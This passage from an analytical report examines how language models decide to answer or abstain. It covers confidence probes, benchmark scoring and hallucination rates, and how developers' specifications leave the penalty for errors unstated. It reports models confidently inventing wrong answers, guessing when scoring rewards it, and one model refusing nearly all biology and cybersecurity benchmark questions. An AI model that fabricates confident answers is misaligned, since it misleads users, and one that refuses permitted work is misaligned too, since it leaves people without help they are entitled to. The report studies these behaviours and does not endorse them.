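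The fitted curves show how each model treats an answer with 80% confidence. At that confidence, a model that followed the instruction would always answer when the threshold is 50% and always abstain when it is 90%. The last two columns are calculated from the published fits.

| Model | Threshold at which both choices were equally likely | Chance of abstaining at a threshold of 50% | Chance of abstaining at a threshold of 90% |
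|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 53% | 81% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 45% | 90% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76% | 34% | 59% |
| Qwen 80B | 67% | 36% | 69% |
| Full compliance | 80% | 0% | 100% |

DeepSeek's midpoint is nearly correct, and Kumaran and colleagues describe the model as essentially well calibrated. But its decisions change so gradually with the threshold that it would wrongly abstain 34% of the time when the threshold is 50% and wrongly answer 41% of the time when it is 90%.

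Raising the threshold also did little to improve the answers GPT-4o still gave. Their accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point for every 10-point rise in the threshold.

### What token probability and verbal confidence leave out

Token probability and verbal confidence each helped predict abstention even when the other was known. For GPT-4o in Phase 2, after allowing for the other factors, the fit was about 0.15 with either measure and 0.22 with both. Each measure also improved predictions for the other three models, although verbal confidence added very little for DeepSeek in Phase 4. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.32 to 0.43. Verbal confidence helped predict which questions a model would decline even though it was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

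To find where both measures come from, Kumaran and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a quantity from the model's internal state. They used Gemma's state in Phase 1 at the last token before its answer. The probes explained 58% of the variation in token-based confidence and 39% of the variation in verbal confidence. Adding one measure to the state did not appreciably improve predictions of the other, but adding the state to either measure improved them a great deal. The researchers conclude that both measures lose information from a richer internal representation. This is unsurprising for token probability, which the model computes from that same state.

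After the researchers removed everything that token probability and verbal confidence could explain, Gemma's internal state still predicted its later abstentions with a ranking quality of 0.77. The researchers don't know what this additional information is, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge of whether the answer is right. A probe for correctness reached only 0.59, and the information it added to the two confidence measures predicted abstention no better than chance.

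### Likely to be right or ready to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested what a model's verbal confidence measures. The model first answers and reports its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. Later it sees its answer again and decides whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Separating these steps means that abstaining no longer takes probability away from the answers.

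If verbal confidence were only an estimate of correctness, it should predict abstentions about as well as it predicts errors. Kumaran compared its ranking quality for abstention and correctness on two benchmarks, using four models that did not reason step by step. Verbal confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 for the ten labels and 0.20 for a 0-to-100 scale. For token probability, the median difference was only 0.02. The pattern for verbal confidence also held in four reasoning models, across different prompt framings, and on free-form questions from Humanity's Last Exam, so it doesn't depend on multiple choice.

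A model that abstains whenever a noisy estimate falls below a cut-off would produce a similar difference, because its decisions would follow the estimate more closely than the truth. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that token probability could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention, but it separated right from wrong answers barely better than chance. Kumaran interprets this remainder as readiness to commit to an answer. It could also reflect an error in the model's internal estimate that affects both the confidence it states and whether it abstains. Either way, verbal confidence is better evidence of whether the model will abstain than of whether its answer is right.

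Measurements inside Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 support this. Right after the model answered, and before any prompt about abstaining, its internal state encoded whether it would later abstain. The direction encoding this decision was nearly at right angles to the one for correctness, so moving the state along one barely changes its position along the other. In Gemma 4, Kumaran derived a steering direction for verbal confidence from these earlier states, and steering along it changed later abstentions. This largely answers the objection that the original steering direction came from the abstention task itself, though only for Gemma 4.

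### Reading correctness from hidden states

The correctness signal was weak in Gemma, but internal states may contain more information about errors in other models. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes worked best on the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table shows how well each method ranks right answers above wrong ones on trivia, on sentences with ambiguous pronouns (Winobias) and on math, using the best version of each rival method.

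| Model and task | Token probability | P(True) | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, pronouns | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, math | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, pronouns | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, math | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

The probe on Gemma read the model's state before the answer, which may explain part of its lower score. But Orgad and colleagues' probe reached 0.76 for Mistral on trivia even when it read the state at the end of the question. The models, questions and use of multiple choice also differ, and no experiment here separates their effects.

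A probe needs labelled answers for training and may not work on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred only between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks, the probes were no better than token probabilities. Results from a probe trained on trivia are therefore poor evidence about an assistant's medical arithmetic.

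A state can also contain information that the model doesn't use. In some cases the probe identified the right answer among several that a model had generated, although the model usually gave a wrong one. Orgad and colleagues' results show that developers could build better external thresholds from internal states. The study did not test whether models already use these signals to decide when to abstain, and it excluded replies in which the model declined to answer.

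### A default of declining, switched off by familiar names

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a mechanism for abstention that doesn't require an estimate of the answer's correctness. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by building a partial copy of it out of features, components that often correspond to a recognizable concept. They traced how features influence one another on a given prompt, then tested the proposed mechanism by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

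In this account, a circuit for declining to answer is active by default, and features for known people and things suppress it. A question about Michael Jordan activates those features, so the model answers, while an unknown name leaves the circuit active. The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name can be familiar enough to suppress the circuit, so the model invents an answer.

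Familiarity with a subject is a crude substitute for confidence in an answer. A model may know thousands of facts about a footballer but not the name of the footballer's first school. If the circuit controls a decision, the implied threshold will seem lower for questions about famous people than for questions about obscure ones, even when the chance of being right is the same. Kumaran and colleagues' Gemma results are compatible with familiarity having some influence. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, the model's internal state contained no usable information about confidence but still predicted abstention slightly better than chance. Kumaran and colleagues did not test whether familiarity was the reason.

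The evidence for the circuit is narrower than the evidence for a link between confidence and abstention. Lindsey and colleagues found that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists in certain contexts. The cases don't show how often the circuit determines whether Haiku answers, or whether newer models have it.

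### A cut-off that the penalty does not move

In the RiskEval experiment, Wang and colleagues found that abstention hardly changed as the stated penalty rose to 100. Confidence could still drive abstention. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence is above 40%, so that its confidence determines every decision. When the penalty rises from 1 to 100, the cut-off it should use rises from 50% to 99%. If it keeps using 40%, its abstention rate won't change. Kumaran and colleagues' first three phases test whether decisions depend on confidence, while RiskEval tests whether the penalty moves the cut-off.

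The models' cut-offs did move in Phase 4, but the task was easier than in RiskEval because the prompt stated the threshold instead of leaving the models to work it out from the penalty. Even so, GPT-4o adjusted too little. When the stated threshold rose from 10% to 50%, the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain rose only from about 60% to about 82%, according to the fitted curve.

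Paraphrasing the prompt changed how Gemma used its confidence. Its Phase 1 confidence was the same under both prompts, because the researchers measured it before stating any threshold.

Kumaran's later results also make RiskEval harder to interpret, because RiskEval's consistency measure treats stated confidence as the model's estimate of its chance of being right. If stated confidence partly reflects readiness to commit to an answer, a model that reports 70% and still answers when the penalty for an error is 9 may not have internally estimated a 30% chance of error and ignored it. Answering still loses points on average if the model's true chance of being right is 70%.

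The model's internal confidence is therefore worth auditing, but auditors have to compare it with both the correctness of the model's answers and its decisions to answer or abstain. Developers can measure it in their own models, while outsiders can probe or steer only models whose internal states they can access. A direct test would measure confidence before telling the model about any penalty for error, then vary the penalty and check whether the same confidence leads to a different decision. Phase 4 ran a similar test with thresholds, but none of these experiments ran it with penalties.

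## What developers say errors cost, and how often their assistants abstain

To judge whether an assistant abstains often enough, an auditor needs to know how much worse an error is than an abstention. In experiments so far, researchers have set that penalty themselves. For a deployed assistant, the developer sets it, whether or not anyone writes it down, so an auditor would start with the developer's documents on how the assistant should behave.

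### OpenAI's ranking of outcomes

OpenAI's *Model Spec* is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In the version of October 27, 2025, the section on expressing uncertainty ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The assistant should generally mention its doubts when knowing about them would, or should, change what the user does. OpenAI also asks for more caution when a mistake could lead to financial loss or physical harm.

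OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates. The December 18, 2025 update mainly concerned teenage users. The August 18, 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false premises, removed outdated guidance for older models that don't reason before answering, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes don't mention a change to the ranking.

In one of OpenAI's worked examples of the rule, a user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin", which is a string of 32 characters that a program computes from the word. The assistant should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool. A wrong guess breaks the rule even if the assistant adds "I believe", and is worse without that hedge.

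An assistant can also break the rules by abstaining, for example by answering a hard competition problem with "This question is too hard for me". A response has only "minor issues" if the assistant tries two approaches, fails and says so. The same is true if it gives a flawed solution and points out the doubtful step, even though the ranking puts no answer above a hedged wrong one. The examples therefore take effort into account, which the ranking leaves out.

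A count of "I don't know" replies will miss some abstentions. If the assistant is unsure of a detail that the reply doesn't need, OpenAI wants it to omit the detail without comment.

### Anthropic's preference for judgment

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) is the counterpart for Claude. Its main authors, Askell and Carlsmith, generally prefer cultivating good judgment to laying down rules. They acknowledge that rules make violations easier to identify and that judgment comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". They also think clear rules make most sense where errors have severe consequences. By that reasoning, a stated threshold would suit questions about drug doses, but the constitution doesn't give one.

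Askell and Carlsmith do tell Claude never to regard an unhelpful reply as automatically safe, because it may deprive someone of useful information and damage Anthropic's reputation. The passage mostly concerns requests that could lead to harm, but a user who gets "I don't know" also goes without an answer. Counting that loss lowers the threshold for answering, as it did earlier for the user whose decision couldn't wait, but Anthropic doesn't say by how much.

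*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the constitution's list of honesty properties, which includes being "calibrated". Calibration doesn't set a threshold for answering either, because the assistant in the first section is equally well calibrated whether its threshold is 30% confidence or 90%.

Neither company's document assigns a numerical penalty to errors. In its 2025 article for general readers, OpenAI recommended penalizing confident errors more than uncertainty, but any penalty above zero would satisfy that recommendation.

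### Why no abstention rate can violate a ranking

In its simple form, OpenAI's ranking puts a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. If a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, the ranking requires only that a wrong answer lose some positive number of points *L*. The threshold *L*/(1 + *L*) can then take any value strictly between 0 and 1, because any threshold *t* in that range corresponds to a positive penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*).

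The calibrated assistant from the first section has 80% confidence in five of its ten answers and 40% in the other five. All of these policies are consistent with the ranking:

| Penalty for an error | Threshold | Questions answered | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.3 | 10 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0 | 100% |

Critics who think the assistant guesses too much and critics who think it is too timid to be useful can both cite the ranking, and the developer can cite it in reply to either. An abstention rate can be evidence of a violation only if someone specifies the penalty for an error.

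The full ranking with hedged answers is no more definite. Suppose a confident correct answer is worth 1 point, a hedged correct answer 0.8, abstaining 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −4. If *p* is the probability that the answer is correct, a hedged answer has a higher expected score than abstaining when 0.8*p* > 1 − *p*. The assistant should therefore abstain when *p* is below 56%, hedge between 56% and 94%, and answer plainly above 94%, where a confident answer has a higher expected score than a hedged one.

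If the hedged outcomes are instead worth 0.2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, the order stays the same, but hedging is never the best choice. The assistant should abstain below 80% confidence and answer plainly above it. OpenAI's order is therefore compatible with an assistant that hedges most of its answers and with one that never hedges.

Under this ranking, an assistant loses points if it gives an answer that has no chance of being right, whatever the positive penalty, or withholds one that is certain to be right. The ranking also excludes accuracy as a scoring rule, because accuracy scores an error the same as an abstention, which makes the threshold exactly 0.

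### The penalties hidden in benchmark scores

Developers still report accuracy on most tests. Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten influential benchmarks in the 2025 version of their work and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The nine include GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, which measure the share of right answers, and SWE-bench, which measures the share of software problems a model fixes.

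The exception is WildBench, in which a language model marks replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. "I don't know" can earn some points, but the marking guide ranks a fair reply with factual errors above a reply that doesn't help the user, so a hallucination may score higher than an admission of ignorance. OpenAI ranks the two in the opposite order, while accuracy gives both the same score.

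OpenAI argues that adding a few tests that penalize errors won't change much while the main tests reward guessing. The newer tests most often deduct one point for a wrong answer. Some recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, include the net score described earlier, which has a threshold of 0.5. A developer that reports both accuracy and net score has published results for two penalties, zero and one point, without saying which it wants its assistant to follow.

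The choice can change which model comes first. On the original version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, and a net score of 43. GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, 44, but the top three models for accuracy were all Claude models. Astra could have answered at most about 65% of the questions correctly, so it must have given fewer wrong answers than Fable.

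### What a "hallucination rate" divides by

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, covers business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. It publishes some of the questions and keeps others private, so developers can't train on all of them. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points. This is good evidence that the published questions haven't given models much of an advantage.

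Besides accuracy and net score, the firm reports a hallucination rate. It divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all replies that are not right, which includes wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. Right answers don't enter into it. Here is how that compares with two other ways of reporting errors for a pair of invented assistants that each receive 100 questions:

| | Well-informed assistant | Poorly informed assistant |
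|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 20 |
| Wrong | 5 | 20 |
| Abstained | 5 | 60 |
| Errors as a share of all questions | 5% | 20% |
| Errors as a share of answers given | 5.3% | 50% |
| Errors as a share of replies that are not right | 50% | 25% |

The poorly informed assistant makes four times as many errors as the other, and half of its answers are wrong, yet its hallucination rate is half as high. In its 2025 article, OpenAI used "hallucination rate" to mean errors as a share of all questions. The poorly informed assistant has the higher rate under that definition, so hallucination rates can't be compared unless their denominators are known.

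Artificial Analysis describes its hallucination rate as how often a model answers wrongly when it should have abstained. This assumes that every wrong answer was a bad decision. An assistant with a confidence threshold of 90% and well-calibrated confidence of 95% in each of 100 answers should answer all 100 questions. On average, five of its answers will be wrong. Because it never abstains, its hallucination rate is 100%, even though it was right to answer every question.

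A low rate can be equally misleading, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. A very small model may get close to that by abstaining on nearly everything. The lowest rate on the original version was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. On the current version, LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. The rate is useful for showing how a model behaves on questions it doesn't get right, but readers need to see its accuracy as well.

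### How often the leading models abstain

Claude Fable 5.2 has the three highest net scores on the current version, at three settings for how long it reasons. The net score is the share right minus the share wrong, so readers can calculate the share wrong from the published figures. The remaining responses are partial answers and abstentions, which the published figures don't separate.

| Model and test version | Right | Net score | Wrong | Partial or withheld | Hallucination rate |
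|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, maximum effort, original | 67% | 43 | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Fable 5.2, maximum effort, v1.1 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Fable 5.2, extra-high effort, v1.1 | 78% | 65 | 13% | 9% | 59% |
| Fable 5.2, high effort, v1.1 | 77% | 64 | 13% | 10% | 57% |

Because the inputs are rounded, the calculated shares could be off by a point or two and the hallucination rates by about six.

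Between the two versions of Claude, errors fell by half even though the test became harder. Very little of this drop came from abstaining more often, since abstentions stayed at about 9% of all questions. The newer model answered more questions correctly. It also abstained on 43% of the questions it didn't get right, up from 27%.

At the other extreme, two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on Artificial Analysis' list, at 4%. Neither is among the top three for net score, so neither can have scored above 64. Together, these figures mean that each model answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly and fewer than 5% incorrectly. Each gave a partial answer or none on at least 32%, more than three times Fable's share.

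Which behavior is better depends on the penalty. At a penalty of 1, Fable scores higher. At a penalty of 3, Fable at maximum effort would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43 points per 100 questions, and a Gemini 4 model would do better if it was right on more than 49% of them. At a penalty of 9, Fable would score −29, well below the zero that an assistant would score by never answering, while Gemini would score above zero if it was right on more than 27%. These calculations assume that the answers would stay the same as the penalty rose. A model told about the higher penalty might abstain more, although the earlier experiments give little reason to expect it to abstain enough.

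A year earlier, when it launched the test in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Anthropic led because of its low hallucination rate, while OpenAI and xAI did well mainly through accuracy. The best models then scored only slightly above zero. Claude now leads with the highest accuracy, and Gemini has the lowest hallucination rate. Anthropic published its constitution between those two results. Claude's behavior at both dates is compatible with it, so a reader could not have used it to predict whether Claude would abstain more or less often.

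### Questions that have no right answer

If a question has no answer, an invented answer is always wrong, so it loses points under any penalty above zero. Tests with such questions can therefore show that an assistant's behavior conflicts with its developer's ranking of outcomes, even if the ranking doesn't give the size of the penalty.

*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko and colleagues, is the source of the dog and prednisone example and combines 20 datasets. Some of the questions have no known answer. Others leave out necessary information, rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion as if it were a fact, or depend on outdated information. The datasets also contain answerable questions, which show whether a model abstains on everything.

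Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training a model to reason step by step reduced its abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average, even in math and science, which such training focuses on. A carefully written system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message) raised abstention but didn't fix the underlying problem. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

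These tests can show that a model's behavior conflicts with the ranking, but not why. A model may give a wrong answer because it puts a low penalty on errors, or because it failed to detect that the dog's weight was missing and so rated its answer as probably right.

Developers may also dispute what counts as a failure. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an assistant asked about popular colleges in Rochester should assume the user means the city in New York, list its colleges and offer to try another Rochester. OpenAI counts asking which Rochester the user meant as a violation, because a wrong guess does little harm and the user can easily correct it. For a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, OpenAI wants the assistant to ask for the name of the drug, and it counts both a guess and a flat "I can't answer that" as violations. These examples are the closest OpenAI comes to stating a penalty for error,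 which is low for colleges and high for pills. Asking a question is often better than either answering or abstaining.

### The model and the product

AA-Omniscience and *AbstentionBench* test models, but most people use products such as ChatGPT, which combine a model with other parts. Those parts can change how likely an answer is to be right and whether the assistant gives it.

Web search affects the abstention rate most directly. At a threshold of 0.75, the calibrated assistant answers five of its ten questions. Suppose a search raises its confidence in the other five answers from 40% to 85%, and its accuracy rises to match. It then answers all ten, and its abstention rate falls from 50% to zero with no change in the penalty. OpenAI expects the assistant to search in cases like this, for example to look up the population of Paraguay instead of recalling a figure that is probably out of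 date. A search can also raise confidence without improving the answer, for instance when the page it finds is old. The assistant then answers more often and is wrong more often.

The model that answers a question can also vary, even between two people who ask ChatGPT the same thing on the same day. OpenAI says it made its new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, available to paying ChatGPT customers but not to free users in July 2026. Earlier that year, it switched paying customers who used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The company has also used a router, software that chooses a model for each message, to send sensitive conversations to particular models.

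Settings affect how an assistant answers even when the model stays the same. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question because users preferred faster replies. It also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake, and restored it on February 4. On January 22, it changed the system prompt that gives GPT-5.2 Instant its personality. In March, it released GPT-5.3 Instant, which it described as using fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing".

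That last change helps readers when the caveats removed were unnecessary, but removing a necessary one turns a hedged wrong answer into a confident one, which OpenAI ranks as the worst outcome. OpenAI published no figures on how many caveats of each kind it removed. To measure the change by asking the product the same questions before and after, an outsider would have had to start before the announcement.

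ChatGPT also displays a general notice to check important facts. The notice could justify a lower threshold for answering, but only for users who do check, and it is the same whether the question is about a crossword clue or a drug dose.

Some benchmark scores for Claude Fable 5 include another model's answers, which complicates comparisons between Claude models. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in the firm's general index in its place, mostly science questions, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. The firm counted these answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores with the replacements and another that counted every refusal as a failure. It found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

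Those are safety refusals, but a test that records only "right", "wrong" and "not attempted" doesn't distinguish them from abstentions. A model that declines a biology question because the subject is sensitive would seem to be unsure of the answer. The labels on Fable 5.2's results include "Default Fallback", which suggests that another model may have answered some of its questions too. The blended score is the right one for someone who wants to know what customers get, but it doesn't reveal any one model's threshold for answering.

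### Full Fact's daily questions

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They then marked the replies to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed civic topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

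The staff scored replies on factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency included whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty and acknowledged its limitations, and timeliness included whether it recognized that its knowledge might be out of date. These criteria cover more than abstention, so a chatbot could answer every question and still do well by warning users where the answer was doubtful.

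The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehoods circulating about the more sensitive topics. But some presented old information as current or missed changes to policies or figures. Several also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Chatbots were inconsistent in a handful of cases, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

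The four-nations problem doesn't fit the division into right, wrong and withheld. An answer based on a rule that applies only in England is right for somebody in Leeds but wrong for somebody in Glasgow. The chatbot doesn't need to abstain, since a clause saying where the rule applies would make the answer right for everybody. If the missing clause affects whether somebody can vote or claim support, leaving it out is a more serious error than a wrong date in a trivia quiz, although both would lose 1 point under the net score.

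Repeating questions every day gives information that a single round of testing can't. If a chatbot answers a question correctly on four days out of five, a benchmark that asks once will probably mark it correct, but one user in five will get a wrong answer. Agreement among repeated answers can serve as a measure of confidence, so disagreement is a warning sign. A chatbot whose answer changes from Sunday to Monday when the facts haven't changed should probably have expressed doubt on both days.

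Some of the variation may come from the product instead of the model's uncertainty, and an outside tester can't tell which from the answers alone. OpenAI's notes list at least ten changes to ChatGPT's models, settings or system prompt between January 10 and March 18, 2026. A search engine can also return different pages on different days.

The number of questions limits the conclusions more than the number of days. If 22 questions drawn at random produced no errors, an auditor could say with 95% confidence only that the error rate on such questions was below about 13%. Asking the same 22 for another ten weeks wouldn't lower that limit. Full Fact also chose its questions for their public importance. That suits its purpose, but it means the results can't be used to estimate how often a chatbot misleads its users in general.

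Full Fact's main findings concern whether answers are accurate, up to date and consistent, so they don't include an abstention rate to compare with the 9% for Fable or the 32% or more for Gemini. They do suggest where errors occur in practice, such as when a chatbot reports last year's benefit rate as today's. That figure probably came from a source that was correct at the time, but the chatbot should have treated it as possibly outdated. OpenAI's Model Spec lists outdated information among the causes of uncertainty that an assistant should recognize.

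### What an outsider can test today

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has stated a penalty for errors, so nobody can test whether their assistants' behavior matches one. An auditor can choose a penalty and report the result, as in the calculation that gives Fable 5.2 a score below zero at a penalty of 9. But the company can reply that it never accepted that penalty, and nothing it has published contradicts that.

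OpenAI's request for more caution when the stakes are high is easier to test because it involves a comparison between two situations rather than a specific number. An auditor could pair questions the assistant is equally likely to answer correctly, such as one about a film and one about a drug interaction, and check whether it hedges or abstains more often on the drug question. If it did so less often, its behavior would conflict with the Model Spec, whatever the penalties for error were. Matching the pairs is difficult because it requires either a good measure of the assistant's confidence or enough similar questions to estimate its accuracy on each kind.

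In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) announced tests that OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. They describe the Spec as a "north star" for systems that the company is still bringing into line. An outside auditor could build a simpler test from the worked examples by inventing thousands of meaningless strings and asking an assistant without tools for the MD5 hash of each. There are 2¹²⁸ possible hashes, so a guess has practically no chance of being right, and an assistant that hasn't worked out the hash should abstain at any penalty for error worth considering.

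Such a test would catch an assistant that makes up answers when it has no relevant information. But it couldn't distinguish an assistant that answers at 55% confidence from one that requires 95%, and most of the disagreement about how often assistants should abstain concerns questions in that range.

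## What answers and abstentions alone reveal about a threshold

An auditor who sees only an assistant's replies can count its abstentions, but the count depends on both the assistant's threshold and how much it knows. Suppose two assistants have calibrated confidence and the same threshold of 0.75. Each is 95% sure of some answers and 50% sure of the rest. If one is 95% sure more often than the other, it will abstain less often on the same questions, even though their thresholds are equal.

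| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with 95% confidence | 60% | 20% |
| Questions with 50% confidence | 40% | 80% |
| Abstention rate | 40% | 80% |
| Answered accuracy | 95% | 95% |

B abstains twice as often as A because it knows less, although both treat errors the same way. Moving the threshold to 0.55 or 0.9 wouldn't change any decision, because neither assistant has an answer with confidence between 50% and 95%. The replies are therefore consistent with any penalty from 1 point to just under 19. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't solve it, because all these thresholds produce the same replies.

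Two assistants can also abstain equally often but have different thresholds. An assistant whose confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 abstains on 40% of questions at a threshold of 0.4, while A abstains on 40% at a threshold of 0.75.

### What accuracy can rule out

If a calibrated assistant answers only when its confidence is above *t*, each answer has a better than *t* chance of being right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers should therefore be above *t*, apart from bad luck in the sample. If that accuracy is clearly below *t*, the assistant is miscalibrated, not following the threshold, or both.

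Moon expresses the same test as a score. On the scale where an abstention earns *t* points, a model's lead over the always-abstain baseline is

coverage × (answered accuracy − *t*).

A model scores below the baseline exactly when its accuracy on the questions it answers is below the threshold. For example, at a threshold of 0.75, a model that answers 40% of the questions and gets 65% of those right scores 0.04 points per question below the baseline.

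An accuracy above *t* proves much less. With a threshold of 0.75, an assistant could be 95% sure of its answer to every question but abstain at random on 40% of them. Its accuracy on the questions it answers would be 95%, yet every abstention would break the rule. Another assistant could give 50 answers at 99% confidence and 50 at 60%. Its accuracy would be 79.5%, also above the threshold, although half its answers would break the rule.

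### The outcome test and its flaw

Economists face a similar problem when they look for discrimination in lending. Approval rates can differ between groups of applicants for legitimate reasons, just as abstention rates differ between A and B. Gary Becker proposed looking at outcomes instead. If a bank sets a higher standard for one group, the borrowers it only just accepts from that group should default less often than those it only just accepts from other groups.

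For an assistant, giving an answer corresponds to making a loan, and an error corresponds to a default. An auditor might use the test to check whether an assistant is more cautious about drugs than about films, as OpenAI's Model Spec would require. But the test has a known flaw, called infra-marginality. A standard determines the last case accepted, while the data usually give an average over all accepted cases. These invented figures show how the average can mislead:

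| | Films | Drugs, same threshold | Drugs, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Answers far above the threshold | 20 at 95% | 80 at 95% | 90 at 98% |
| Answers near the threshold | 80 at 80% | 20 at 80% | 10 at 62% |
| Answered accuracy | 83% | 92% | 94% |

In the last column, the assistant is less cautious about drugs than about films, but its accuracy on the questions it answers is the highest in the table. The difference in caution appears only in the answers near the threshold.

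### Asking each question twice

An abstention can't be scored for accuracy, but the auditor can ask the question again and tell the assistant it must answer. The forced answers show how many right answers the assistant withheld. They also provide a second test, because a compliant, calibrated assistant withholds only answers with at most a *t* chance of being right. Its threshold must therefore lie between the accuracy of the answers it withheld and that of the answers it gave.

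For A and B, these accuracies are 50% and 95%, which are the limits of the range of thresholds that fits their decisions. The assistant that abstains at random fails this test at a threshold of 0.75, because 95% of its withheld answers are right. But withholding a right answer isn't necessarily a mistake. At that threshold, A and B should both withhold every answer that has a 50% chance of being right, even though half of those answers would have been right.

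Kalai and colleagues published figures for both kinds of question in their side experiment on SimpleQA. The table gives percentages, except for the net scores, which are points per 100 questions.

| | GPT-5-mini, no rule | GPT-5-mini, told to guess | o4-mini, no rule | o4-mini, told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0 | 21.8 | 20.6 | 20.2 |
| Wrong | 20.8 | 76.7 | 76.8 | 79.3 |
| Abstained | 63.2 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
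| Answered accuracy | 43.5 | 22.1 | 21.1 | 20.3 |
| Net score | −4.8 | −54.9 | −56.2 | −59.1 |

Without a rule, o4-mini got more questions right than GPT-5-mini. When both had to guess, GPT-5-mini got more right, so o4-mini's lead came from guessing more often, not from greater knowledge.

If the answers GPT-5-mini already gave stayed equally accurate, about 9% of its extra guesses were right (5.8 out of 61.7 per 100 questions), as noted earlier. A calibrated system with a single cut-off would therefore have a threshold between 9% and 43%, which corresponds to a penalty between 0.10 and 0.77. GPT-5-mini thus behaved as if an error lost fewer points than a right answer earned. For o4-mini, only upper limits are available, which would be 21% for the threshold and 0.27 for the penalty.

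The prompt stated no rule, so neither model broke one. But neither model's pattern of answers and abstentions fits a calibrated model with the net score's threshold of 0.5. GPT-5-mini's 43% is based on about 1,590 answered questions, with a margin of error of roughly 2.4 points.

The 9% estimate assumes that the original answers stayed equally accurate when GPT-5-mini was told to guess. The published totals don't link the two replies to each question, so without that assumption, the share of right answers among the withheld ones could be anything from zero to about a third. The model also still abstained on 1.5% of the questions when told to guess. Answering all of those correctly would raise the estimate to 11.6%. The implied threshold describes the model's actual chance of being right, which may differ from its confidence. An overconfident model could answer only when its confidence was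 at least 0.75 and still get just 43% of its answers right.

### When the forced answer isn't the withheld answer

The estimate for GPT-5-mini assumes that a model's answers stay the same when it is told to guess, but some of o4-mini's must have changed from right to wrong. When told to guess, o4-mini answered more questions but got 0.4 percentage points fewer right, so subtracting its totals would give a negative number of right answers among those it had withheld. The drop is small enough to be chance, since the researchers generated new replies for each prompt. A drop of the same size in GPT-5-mini would raise the estimated share of right answers among those it withheld only from 9% to 10%.

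The problem can be larger in other comparisons. Moon's two checks for such changes gave very different results. One used only unchanged answers, and the other scored each reply's own answer.

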